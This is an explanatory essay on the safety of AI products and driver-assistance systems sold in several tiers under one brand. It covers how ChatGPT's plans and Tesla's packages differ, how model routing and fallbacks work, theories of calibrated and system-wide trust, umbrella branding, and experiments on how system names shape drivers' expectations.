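# The safety of AI products sold in several tiers under one brand

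## What product tiers are and how they are made

Companies that sell AI systems usually offer more than one version. A chatbot has a free plan and several paid ones, for example, and a carmaker sells basic driver assistance alongside a more expensive package that handles most of a journey. These versions, called tiers, share a brand but differ in ability, price or safeguards. A variant is the particular model or software build that a tier runs on. A tier may use several variants in one afternoon, and the same variant may serve both free and paid tiers at once.

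Tiers matter for safety because people learn what a product can do partly from using it and partly from its reputation, and either may come from a different tier than the one they are now using. Someone who reads that ChatGPT did well on a medical exam may ask about a drug dose using a smaller model than the one tested. A driver who has watched a video of a Tesla driving itself across a city may own one that only keeps its distance from the car ahead. Whether people make such mistakes is an open question, and so is whether developers should publish safety tests and incident reports for each tier separately. Both answers depend on what the tiers contain, which is harder to establish than one might expect.

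### ChatGPT's plans

OpenAI, the American company that runs ChatGPT, offers individuals four plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and sells Business and Enterprise plans to organisations. On 6 August 2026 it gave Plus and Pro users an updated model called GPT-5.6 Sol and announced that Free and Go users would move to GPT-5.6 Luna that week. Both belong to a family of three models introduced a month earlier in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards. This one describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest.

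The default models have changed since then. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the paid plans began switching to GPT-6 Sol on 7 October, and Free and Go users were to start getting GPT-6 Luna the next day. GPT-6.2 followed in November. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that it had launched in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for long projects and for programming. It is now reaching ordinary chat on the paid plans.

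OpenAI's public statements contradict each other about which model the free plans use. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page that OpenAI updated in early December, lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, which dates from about the end of October, lists the same model. Both pages postdate the October announcement and probably outweigh it, so GPT-5.6 Luna is the likelier default today. But OpenAI may have started the move to GPT-6 Luna without finishing it, or may not have corrected the help pages.

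The prices below are for the United States. OpenAI listed Go at $8 and Plus at $20 when it introduced Go there. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes three Pro plans, which differ mainly in how much use they include.

ChatGPT's plans in early December 2026, for ordinary chat:

| Plan | Monthly price | Default model | Deeper reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna (GPT-6 Luna in the October release notes) | A "Think" button, which uses the same Luna model |
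| Go | $8 | As Free | As Free |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 where it has arrived, otherwise GPT-6 Sol | Medium and High |
| Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | As Plus | Medium, High, Extra High, and GPT-6 Pro |
| Business and Enterprise | Per seat | As Plus, subject to the administrator's settings | As Pro, subject to the administrator's settings |

Tier names don't reliably show how models rank. Sol was the top model in the GPT-5.6 family, but in the GPT-6 family it is the mid-tier, economical choice for everyday work, below a larger model called Astra. "Pro" is the name of both a group of subscriptions and a reasoning option, and OpenAI has to explain to subscribers that a Pro subscription does not include unlimited use of the Pro option. The Pro option also still runs on GPT-6 Astra, while the faster options have moved to 6.2.

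Even a full model name can refer to two builds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August models, describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. The August version went into ordinary chat, while people in Codex and Work continued to use the July version. OpenAI treats them as distinct models and identifies them in the card by month of release.

### Driving levels and Tesla's packages

Engineers classify driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 under J3016, a standard maintained by SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering. A Level 2 system controls both, and the driver must supervise it at all times. From Level 3 up, the system is called an automated driving system and does all the driving under set conditions. The person at the wheel of a Level 3 car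 may look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's driverless taxis, nobody needs to be ready to take over while the conditions hold. A Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions.

The SAE scale of driving automation classifies systems by who has to watch the road, not by how well they drive. A system that weaves within its lane on an empty motorway and one that crosses a city with almost no corrections from the driver can both be Level 2, because in both the driver is responsible for noticing when something goes wrong.

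Tesla illustrates this, since everything it was selling to private owners in early 2026 was at Level 2 or below. In January 2026 it stopped fitting lane-keeping as standard to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in the United States and Canada, which ended the basic Autopilot package there. California's vehicle regulator had ruled the name "Autopilot" misleading a month earlier. From mid-February, Tesla offered its most capable package, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), only by subscription, where buyers could previously also pay once and keep it.

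Tesla's driving packages in the United States in February 2026:

| Package | What it does | Status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-Aware Cruise Control | Holds a speed and a distance from the car ahead; the driver steers | Standard on new Model 3 and Model Y | 1 |
| Autopilot | Adds steering within the lane | Gone from new Model 3 and Model Y; remains in many older cars | 2 |
| Enhanced Autopilot | Adds motorway lane changes, parking and short low-speed moves without a driver inside | Off sale; remains in older cars | 2 |
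| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Steers, brakes, turns and follows a route on most roads while the driver watches | Subscription, $99 a month | 2 |

Two owners who bought the same package, in cars that look alike from the driver's seat, could have quite different systems steering for them, because the software also depends on the car's hardware. Tesla fitted its cars with a computer called Hardware 3 from 2019 until about 2023, when it began switching to Hardware 4, a faster computer that came with sharper cameras. Both run software called Full Self-Driving. But version 13, released at the end of 2024, and version 14, released in October 2025, went to Hardware 4, while owners of Hardware 3 cars stayed on a branch of version 12. Elon Musk, the chief executive, conceded in January 2025 that Hardware 3 would need replacing before those cars could drive unsupervised. In October 2025 Tesla told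 investors that it planned to release a reduced "v14 Lite" for Hardware 3 in the second quarter of 2026.

Tesla also runs a taxi service, Robotaxi, which opened in Austin in June 2025 with a company employee in the passenger seat. Its cars use a different build of the software from the one private owners get. Private buyers could not order the Robotaxi build in early 2026, although the publicity for it attached to the same brand.

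### How the tiers come to differ

The cheapest way to run a chatbot for a very large number of people is to give most of them a small model. Developers often make a small model from a large one by distillation. They run a large number of prompts through the large model (the teacher), record its outputs, and train a smaller model (the student) to reproduce them.

In the form that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's whole spread of probabilities over possible answers. The teacher produces a raw score $z_i$ for each candidate, and the developer turns the scores into probabilities with

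$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is a "temperature". Raising $T$ flattens the spread, so that the student also picks up which wrong answers came close to being right. A simpler form skips the probabilities and has the student imitate finished text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it took about 800,000 examples gathered with the help of its reasoning model R1 and used them to train six existing smaller models. R1 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model; the smallest of the six has 1.5 billion. All six carry "R1" in their names.

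Distillation transfers a larger model's abilities unevenly. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reports that human raters scored small models trained on ChatGPT's answers about as highly as ChatGPT itself, but targeted tests of factual accuracy showed much less improvement. The small models had learned ChatGPT's style without most of its knowledge, and style is what a casual user sees. Small models in 2026 are much stronger than those in the study and beat the large models of 2023 on most tests, so the size of the gap has surely changed. Developers can also train small models from scratch, so "mini" in a name does not show that a model was distilled.

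Quantisation stores each of a model's parameters less precisely without changing how many there are. Suppose the parameters in one block of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.8, and the developer stores each in four bits as a whole number from −7 to 7. The step between neighbouring values is then 0.8/7, or about 0.114. A parameter of 0.30 is 2.6 steps from zero, so it rounds to 3, and the model then uses 0.34 instead. Millions of such errors partly cancel out. They seldom make a noticeable difference at eight bits, but at four or fewer they can begin to show, often first on long or unusual tasks. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at sixteen bits per parameter and 35 at four. A quantised model looks the same as the original from the outside, and a provider can swap one for the other without changing the name.

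A third way to make tiers is to vary reasoning effort, which is how much the provider lets a chatbot work through a problem in text before it answers. This doesn't change the model's parameters. In ChatGPT, a slider sets reasoning effort from Instant to Extra High. Effort is separate from model size, so when a free user presses Think, OpenAI gives Luna more time instead of switching to Sol. OpenAI shows the button beside an offer to upgrade, in a dialog headed "Get smarter answers", which presents the two as alternative ways to get the same thing.

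The "pro" options, which sit above the slider, make several attempts at once and combine them. OpenAI called this "parallel test time compute" when describing the pro setting of GPT-5, released in August 2025. How much it helps depends on how the system chooses among the attempts. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and the system can recognise a right answer, five independent attempts succeed with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. If the system can only take a majority vote, and the wrong attempts all give the same answer, the probability falls to 32%, below that of a single attempt. Parallel attempts therefore help most with mathematics and code, where checking is easier than solving, and less with questions such as whether to leave one's job. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Pro has also been able to set several agents to work on different parts of a task since October 2026.

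Plans can differ in how much of a conversation the same model can take in. During the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI limited its Instant model to 16,000 tokens on the Free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro (a token is a piece of text, usually somewhat shorter than a word). Now, when a free chat reaches its limit, ChatGPT may offer to continue in a new chat with a summary of the old one, and OpenAI warns that the summary can leave out earlier instructions. Someone who mentioned an allergy at the start of a long conversation about medicines might reasonably assume that ChatGPT was still taking it into account.

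Safeguards also vary by plan, model and user age. OpenAI adapted the protections around Sol, Terra and Luna to what each model can do. It applies tighter limits on topics such as sexual content and eating advice for anyone it believes to be under 18, so two people using the same model on the Free plan can get different answers to the same question. OpenAI also restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, which it offers for life sciences research, to those who pass a "trusted-access" check, and a subscription alone is not enough.

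In cars, the differences between tiers begin with physical parts. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, announced a driving system called God's Eye in February 2025 and put it in nearly its whole range, in three versions. God's Eye A, for the luxury brand Yangwang, has three lidars, sensors that measure distance directly with laser pulses. God's Eye B, for the Denza brand and the better BYD models, has at least one. God's Eye C has no lidar and relies on cameras, radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors. BYD fitted it to cars as cheap as the Seagull, a hatchback that cost about 70,000 yuan, or less than $10,000. The computers also differ, roughly in line with the versions' alternative names, DiPilot 600, 300 and 100. At launch, A and B were to follow a route through city streets, while C did so on motorways and fast urban roads.

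A missing sensor, such as a lidar, is a different kind of limitation from a small model because a software update cannot add it. A camera system has to infer distance from an object's appearance, and it has most trouble with objects that look like nothing in its training, such as an overturned lorry seen from behind at night. More sensors do not guarantee better driving, however. Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y in North America in 2021 and began dropping ultrasonic sensors the following year, arguing that good enough software can drive on cameras alone. It is reasonable to compare God's Eye A with God's Eye C by their parts, since one company built both, but much less informative to compare either with a Tesla that way.

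### How the tier can change during use

In ChatGPT, a tier can change from one message to the next, so it is not always something a customer picks and keeps.

The clearest case is GPT-5. At launch, OpenAI described it as a single system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router, which is software that decides which model answers a given message. The router considered the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, whether the answer needed tools such as web search, and explicit requests, so typing "think hard about this" could bring in the reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on data that included whether users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often the answers were correct. When a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. This is a fallback, a switch to a weaker or more restricted model. Counting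 the minis, an ordinary GPT-5 chat could use at least four variants, and the pro setting was a fifth.

OpenAI had a decent reason to let software choose the model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the old menu of models "a very confusing mess", and users who cannot tell which model suits a question may well be better off not choosing. But the launch went badly. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model and resented losing control once they learned otherwise. OpenAI said within days that it had fixed faults in the routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routers, told Goldman that the system might be sending parts of one query to different models, which would explain self-contradictory answers, though he could not confirm it.

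In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, which it presented as a safeguard. When a message touched on what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "sensitive or emotional topics", the system could pass it to a stricter model. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT did not notify users of it, although it would say which model was active if asked. One user's technical review found that harmless personal remarks and questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered the switch. This finding comes from one person's tests, though others said they could reproduce it. The measure may have been a good safeguard, but it also meant that a person could form an impression of "ChatGPT" from a conversation in which two models had written the replies, with the more careful one used when the subject grew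 serious.

OpenAI removed its first router for most users in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, drawing on reporting by WIRED, described how Free and Go users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model of its series, unless they chose reasoning by hand. OpenAI told WIRED that these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said the router had lowered the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Cost may also have been a factor, because reasoning answers are more expensive to produce. Altman had said shortly after the launch that the router raised the share of free users who reached a reasoning model from under 1% to 7%, and of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

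The same figures suggest that, if free users went back to their old habits after the rollback, most of those the router had been sending to a stronger model stopped getting one, even though the brand and their plan stayed the same. The rollback also ended the forwarding of their messages that showed signs of distress. OpenAI justified this by citing better scores for GPT-5.2 Instant on safety benchmarks. Those scores are relevant, but they compare models on prepared tests and don't show how the new arrangement worked for real people in trouble.

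Today's ChatGPT still switches on its own, but less than before. OpenAI says that on Plus and Pro, Instant does not move to deeper thinking for a hard question, even when the user asks it to "think harder," a request that worked in August 2025. Business workspaces have a setting that adds thinking automatically, so the same prompt could be handled differently in someone's work and home accounts.

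Expensive plans also still have fallbacks. When subscribers who pay $200 a month use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium effort, a weaker model from the previous family. For the ordinary thinking levels, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model" once the limit is reached. For voice, however, OpenAI stopped switching Plus and Pro users to a mini model at their limit in September 2026. In the same update, it moved Go users to the mini model altogether.

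A company can also change which model a user gets without a usage limit or a router being involved. An option called "Latest" now selects GPT-6.2 for some people and GPT-6 for others. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October, OpenAI noted that one of the presets in Work might now give some Plus and Pro users Terra at medium effort instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort.

A car's driving software can also change after purchase. Tesla sends out updates over the air, so the system that someone learned to supervise in March may behave differently at a particular junction in April. Rain or glare on a camera can also reduce what Full Self-Driving can do during a trip. Unlike the unannounced switches in ChatGPT, this change triggers a message on the car's display. The designers evidently saw that a driver who must be ready to take over needs to know immediately when the system has become weaker. A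 person reading medical advice from a fallback model also needs to know, but has more time to act.

### Behavioural safety and dangerous capability

The question of whether a cheaper tier is less safe combines two questions, one about behavioural safety and one about dangerous capabilities. Behavioural safety concerns whether a system's answers or actions harm its users or people around them, for example by giving a wrong dose, replying carelessly to someone in crisis, or letting a car drift towards a barrier. The person harmed is usually the user. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm if misused, such as the ability to give real help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's computers. Here the threat comes from the user, and the harm happens because the model does the task well.

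A weaker model may therefore make more factual mistakes and miss more warning signs, but its weakness also makes it less useful to a would-be attacker. OpenAI tests for these two kinds of risk at different reasoning settings. It runs behavioural tests at the lowest setting, where most use takes place, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. It called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm.

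A year later, the cheap tier had reached that threshold. OpenAI rates both Sol and Luna, the model it gives away, as High for biological and chemical risk and for cybersecurity. In the August tests, each model passed the company's warning marks on three of four biological evaluations. Sol was still more useful for ordinary purposes, scoring 54.0 to Luna's 44.1 on a test of answers to clinicians. The threshold is a coarse measure, and two models on the same side of it need not be equally dangerous. But it is no longer safe to assume that OpenAI's free tier is too weak to misuse, because small models keep improving while the threshold stays roughly where it was.

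Paying more does not always buy better behaviour either. Higher tiers tend to be the first to get the ability to act. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that work through a user's connected apps between conversations, and offered them first to Pro and Business Premium users. A chatbot that only writes can mislead its user, but an agent with access to an email account can also send the wrong message to the wrong person. Even if the agent errs less often, a single error may do more harm. Similarly, Full Self-Driving has to handle cyclists and unprotected turns, which cruise control on a motorway leaves to the driver.

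### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when people rely on a system as much as its reliability at the task warrants. The human factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See gave this idea its standard form in 2004. Overtrust is relying on a system more than it deserves, and undertrust is relying on it less. Undertrust has drawbacks too, as when a driver switches off a good emergency brake. Trust transfer occurs when people carry trust or distrust over from one tier or system to another.

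Well-calibrated trust depends on the task as well as the system. A paid tier and a free tier might both correct spelling almost perfectly, while the paid tier gets one in 20 questions about drug interactions wrong and the free tier gets one in five wrong. A person who accepts spelling corrections unchecked is well calibrated on both tiers. Drug answers need checking on both, and more so on the free tier, but users can only adjust how much they check if they know which tier they have.

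Experience corrects misplaced trust slowly when failures are rare. If a Level 2 system makes one serious mistake every 10,000 miles, someone who drives 30 miles a day would on average see the first after about 11 months. Until then, the owner can learn almost nothing from driving about whether the system makes such a mistake every 10,000 miles or every 100,000, and a friend's account of a newer Tesla may influence the owner's view more than their own time on the road.

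## Theory: why a shared name could misplace trust

A person who knows one tier of a product has some reason to expect similar quality from another, because the same engineers often built both and may have distilled one model from the other. People misplace their trust when they carry over more of it than the similarity between the tiers justifies.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) applies trust transfer to the move from familiar to new technology. For example, someone who trusts search engines may trust a chatbot before trying it. Two tiers of one chatbot are much more alike than a chatbot and a search engine, so more trust should transfer between them. The main theories, which come from psychology and economics and predate today's chatbots, differ on how much more and in which direction.

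### How closely trust follows the parts of a system

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on trust between people and considers how far it applies to machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that may or may not follow from trust. A driver can trust lane-keeping and still steer by hand because the trip is too short to bother switching it on.

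Trust can be about right on average and still match a system's ability badly. Lee and See describe this mismatch using the terms resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it changes about as much as the system's ability does. Suppose one tier gets 95% of questions right and another gets 80%, but a user believes the figures are 90% and 88%. The user has ranked the tiers correctly but sees a gap of 2 points instead of 15, so the resolution is poor, and they will probably treat both tiers alike.

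Specificity describes what a person's trust attaches to. Someone with high functional specificity judges each function or mode separately, while someone with low functional specificity has one opinion of the whole system, such as "ChatGPT" or "Tesla". Temporal specificity is how quickly trust adjusts to changes over time. A person who uses a free account at home and a paid one at work needs functional specificity. A person whose chat has just fallen back to a smaller model also needs temporal specificity, and has to notice the change first.

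According to Lee and See, people base trust on what a system has done (performance), how it works (process) and what its designers intended it to do (purpose). Long-standing users can judge a system by its past performance, but new users have little more than a description to go on and may start with a good deal of trust based on purpose alone. Lee and See cite a study in which people thought a television set had better content when they believed it was a specialist set that showed only news than when they believed it was a general one.

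People also judge by category. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the profession's training and regulation, even when they know nothing about the individual. Brand names plausibly work the same way. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports that 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it ranked it among their three most trusted platforms. The figure for Google's Gemini was 60%. Judging by category saves effort, but it fails when something is not typical of its category, as may be true of a small model sold under a famous name.

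### One estimate or several

Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, compared two hypotheses about people who use several automated aids at once. Under component-specific trust, a person judges each aid by its own record. Under system-wide trust, the person judges the aids together, so a fault in one affects trust in the others. Their participants, who watched two gauges during a simulated drone flight, seemed to form "one overall perceived reliability value", which fits system-wide trust. Some later experiments have supported that hypothesis, and others have supported component-specific trust.

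Researchers have described system-wide trust in ways that lead to different predictions about tiers. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) defines it as judging an aid's reliability by the system as a whole. If people do that by averaging, good components should raise trust in bad ones as well as lose trust because of them. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) mentions only the downward effect, in which an unreliable aid reduces trust in its neighbours.

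If only losses of trust spread between tiers, a bad experience with the free tier would make people trust the paid tier less, but a good experience with the paid tier would not make them trust the free tier more. Overtrust in the free tier, the more dangerous error, would then need another explanation. Lee and See give some support to the idea that only losses spread, since they report that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour.

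Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, found no theoretical guidance on when to expect one pattern or the other. They argued that users divide a system into components according to what the interface shows them, regardless of how many algorithms run behind it. By that reasoning, people should tend to form a single estimate of ChatGPT, which presents several models through one chat window, and separate estimates of a car's cruise control and parking aid, which have their own buttons.

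People may also fall somewhere between the two hypotheses. A simple way to write this is

$$b_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,\bar{r}$$

where $b_i$ is how reliable the user believes tier $i$ to be, $r_i$ is that tier's own record as the user has seen it, and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all the user's experience with the brand. When $w$ is 0, trust is fully component-specific. When $w$ is 1, the user has one estimate for everything. Lopez and colleagues count any spillover at all as system-wide trust, so by their definition even a $w$ of 0.1 would qualify, though it would rarely change what anyone does.

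### A worked example with two tiers

Suppose a chatbot's paid tier is right 95% of the time and its free tier 80%. A user checks answers until they believe the chatbot is more than 90% reliable, and then stops. If they estimated each tier's reliability separately, they would keep checking the free tier after they stopped checking the paid one.

Now suppose the user keeps one estimate for the brand and gets 70% of their answers from the paid tier. The estimate is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%, or 90.5%, so the user stops checking answers from both tiers. Of every 100 answers, 30 come from the free tier, and one in five of those is wrong. The user would therefore accept, on average, six wrong answers that someone with separate estimates would have checked.

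If only 30% of the user's experience is with the paid tier, the estimate is 84.5%. The user then checks everything, including paid answers that already meet their standard. The user switches from one error to the other when the paid tier makes up two-thirds of their experience. Two people with the same accounts and standards could therefore make opposite mistakes just because one uses the chatbot more at work.

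Overtrust also tends to sustain itself. Lee and See point out that people monitor a highly trusted system less often, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Suppose the user in the 70% case has stopped checking and notices only a quarter of the wrong answers. The free tier then seems to be right 95% of the time and the paid tier almost 99%. As new experience replaces old, the user's single estimate of accuracy rises from 90.5% towards about 97.6%.

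The example depends heavily on complete merging. In the 70% case, the believed reliability of the free tier exceeds 90% only if $w$ is above about 0.95. In the 30% case, the believed reliability of the paid tier falls below 90% once $w$ is above about 0.48. With these numbers, moderate spillover therefore causes needless checking but not missed errors. Heavier use of the paid tier lowers the threshold for overtrust, to a $w$ of about 0.74 when that tier makes up 90% of experience.

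The reliability below which trust falls steeply also matters. Lee and See cite estimates from 60% to 90%, and stress that this threshold depends on the system and the situation. A user with a threshold of 60% would check neither tier, whatever they thought of the brand.

### Umbrella branding

Economists call selling several products under one name "umbrella branding". They have mostly studied it for goods whose quality buyers discover only through use. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, say it works mainly because buyers draw conclusions about one product from another.

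In 1988 the economist Birger Wernerfelt proposed a reason those conclusions might be sound. A company that puts an established name on a new product is in effect posting a bond, because if the new product disappoints, buyers think less of the old one too, and the company loses sales of both. A company that knows its new product is poor would do better to launch it under another name, so the shared name is evidence of quality. *Brand Alliances as Signals of Product Quality*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes Wernerfelt's point that sending a false signal leaves the sender worse off than sending none.

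The argument depends on the cost of sharing a name. The 1988 model assumed that launching a product under the old name cost more than launching it under a new one. In *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (2012) admitted that he had never liked this assumption. Sridhar Moorthy, a marketing scholar, had just assumed the opposite and found that a shared name could signal quality only under narrow conditions. Wernerfelt replied that sharing a name has indirect costs, such as the risk to the old product and less freedom to change its price, but he still took Moorthy's results as a sign that the signalling role needed more work.

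Tiers fit this model awkwardly. Wernerfelt considered a product whose quality the company knows and buyers do not. A company with tiers openly sells one as better than another, but buyers do not know how large the gap is or on which tasks it appears.

A result in *Linking Reputations* (Miklós-Thal, 2008) seems closer to the case of tiered AI products. In her model, a shared name can credibly signal that two products' qualities are positively correlated, but it can never fully certify that either is high. Correlation justifies only a limited transfer of trust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that free tiers across the industry are right 75% of the time on average and paid tiers 90%, that both vary between brands by the same amount, and that the correlation between them is 0.6. If one brand's paid tier scores 95%, five points above average, the best simple estimate for its free tier rises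 by 0.6 × 5, or three points, to 78%, whereas a buyer who applied the paid tier's score to the whole brand would expect 95%.

### Why the prediction could fail

Prices and labels may help people judge each tier separately. Someone on a free plan who sees another plan advertised at $200 a month is unlikely to think the company considers the two equal. But a price shows only which tier is supposed to be better, not by how much, and it may lead people to undertrust a free tier on tasks that it does well. Price also doesn't help someone who borrows a relative's Tesla without knowing what the relative paid, or a subscriber whom ChatGPT moves to a weaker model partway through the week without changing the price.

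People also learn from errors, though perhaps too slowly. Lee and See report that trust responds to a fault gradually, in a way that a first-order differential equation describes well. If a system's reliability changes and trust moves from an old level $T_0$ towards a new level $T_1$, then after time $t$ it stands at

$$T(t) = T_1 + (T_0 - T_1)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ measures how slowly the person adjusts. After a time equal to $\tau$, trust has moved 63% of the way. If a usage limit puts someone on a fallback model for only a fifth of that time, trust moves 18% of the way before the stronger model returns.

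The equation comes from studies of people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could find out when a controller had failed. Users of an AI product may never discover that a fluent answer gave the wrong drug dose, and then they can't learn from the error. Expectations formed early may also persist. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students' use of an AI agent, cites research in which people revised their expectations of a multi-purpose AI system only cautiously as they moved between tasks. Users should learn best when a tier fails consistently. Lee and See note that people can still rely sensibly on a faulty system once they know the fault.

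Finally, the company may keep its weakest tier good enough to deserve the trust. Rasmusen (2016) cites a study of a company that put its brand name on a new product. The product failed, and existing customers then bought less of the parent brand. OpenAI has similar reasons to avoid embarrassing failures on its free plan, which is many people's first experience of ChatGPT. However, Hakenes and Peitz found that a company using an umbrella brand may still sometimes choose low quality. Reputation also protects users only against failures that they notice and blame on the brand. For example, a developer could satisfy nearly everyone with a free tier that writes good emails but is unreliable on drug interactions.

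Reputation disciplines the company only because trust and distrust spread between tiers. If each tier had its own name and people judged it only on its own record, fewer of them would overtrust the free tier, but a bad free tier would also hurt sales of the paid tier less.

### Predictions that a study could test

An experimenter could give participants practice with two tiers of known reliability and then record how often they check each tier's answers. Varying one factor at a time would distinguish between the theories.

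| Theory | What to vary | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and See on specificity | Whether each answer shows the tier and its record on that kind of task | Checking follows each tier's reliability more closely when the information is there |
| Component-specific trust | The share of practice on the better tier | No change in either tier's rate of checking, once people have enough practice with both |
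| System-wide trust, by averaging | The same | More practice on the better tier means less checking of both |
| System-wide trust, downward only | The same | More practice on the weaker tier means more checking of the better one; the better tier never reduces checking of the weaker |
| Umbrella branding | Whether the tiers share a name, when participants learn that the paid one did better than expected | Under a shared name, expectations of the free tier rise, but by less than the surprise; under separate names they rise less or not at all |

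The study should measure checking as well as reported trust, because people do not always act on their attitudes. It should also tell only some participants which tier they are using. People who cannot tell the tiers apart have to use one estimate for both, however carefully they reason, so they need a visible label. If people who can see the label still treat the tiers as one, labelling alone will not be enough.

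## Experiments on names and the spread of trust

No published experiment appears to have given the same users two tiers of one AI brand and measured how much they trusted each. Researchers have instead given one system different names, or had people use several systems at once and made one of them fail. The naming experiments differ from the case of tiers, where different systems share a name. They can show that a name changes what people expect of a product, but not that trust in one product carries over to another.

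### Names for driver assistance

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone what they thought was safe to do while a Level 2 system was running. Teoh (2020) reported in *What's in a name?* that each driver answered questions about two system names, chosen at random from five: Autopilot (Tesla), ProPilot Assist (Nissan), Super Cruise (Cadillac), Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) and Traffic Jam Assist (Audi and Acura). According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the interviewers did not name the carmakers or describe what the systems could do.

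Of the people asked about Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% for ProPilot Assist, the next highest. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems. Autopilot also had the highest shares for looking at scenery, reading a book, talking on a phone and texting, while the other four names differed less from one another. About 800 people answered for each name, so chance would seldom move a share by more than three or four points, far less than the 15-point gap on hands-off driving.

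The names also led people to underestimate what a system allowed. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that did not require hands on the wheel, because it tracked the driver's gaze with a camera instead. Yet at most a third of those asked about it thought hands-off driving would be safe.

Tesla rejected the study in a statement quoted in Digital Trends' *Study finds motorists overestimate Autopilot’s capabilities; Tesla disagrees*. It said that the sample did not represent Tesla owners or people who had used Autopilot, that owners get clear instructions, and that anyone who objected to "Autopilot" should presumably object to "automobile" too. Tesla was right about the sample, since few of the drivers had any experience with such systems. The survey measured first impressions, which matter most for people who are choosing or borrowing a car.

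A bigger difficulty for the question of tiers is that Autopilot was already famous in 2018. Many respondents probably recognised the name as Tesla's without being told, so their answers may reflect what they had heard about Tesla's cars as well as what the word suggests, and the survey offers no way to separate the two.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) reports an on-road experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. The researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. All the drivers used the same Cadillac on the same motorway. Half knew its system as "AutonoDrive" and got an introduction that emphasised what it could do. The other half knew it as "DriveAssist" and got an introduction that emphasised its limits and the driver's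 responsibility. The system was actually Super Cruise, and the researchers had covered the car's logos.

Both introductions gave drivers the same safety information, as a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. In the AutonoDrive video, the woman at the wheel put her hands behind her head and smiled, and the narrator read the limitations quickly in a flat voice. In the DriveAssist video, she kept her hands on her lap near the wheel.

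Of the 90 participants, 88 understood that they had to watch the road throughout. But before driving, the AutonoDrive group was more confident that the system would avoid a collision in each of eight situations the researchers described, including a deer walking towards the lane and a neighbouring car moving over. In most of these situations, the system was unlikely to avoid a collision without the driver's help.

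| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first sampled stretch | 81% | 61% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all sampled stretches | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all sampled stretches | 70% | 54% |
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to cars alongside | 44% | 84% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was | 42% | 11% |

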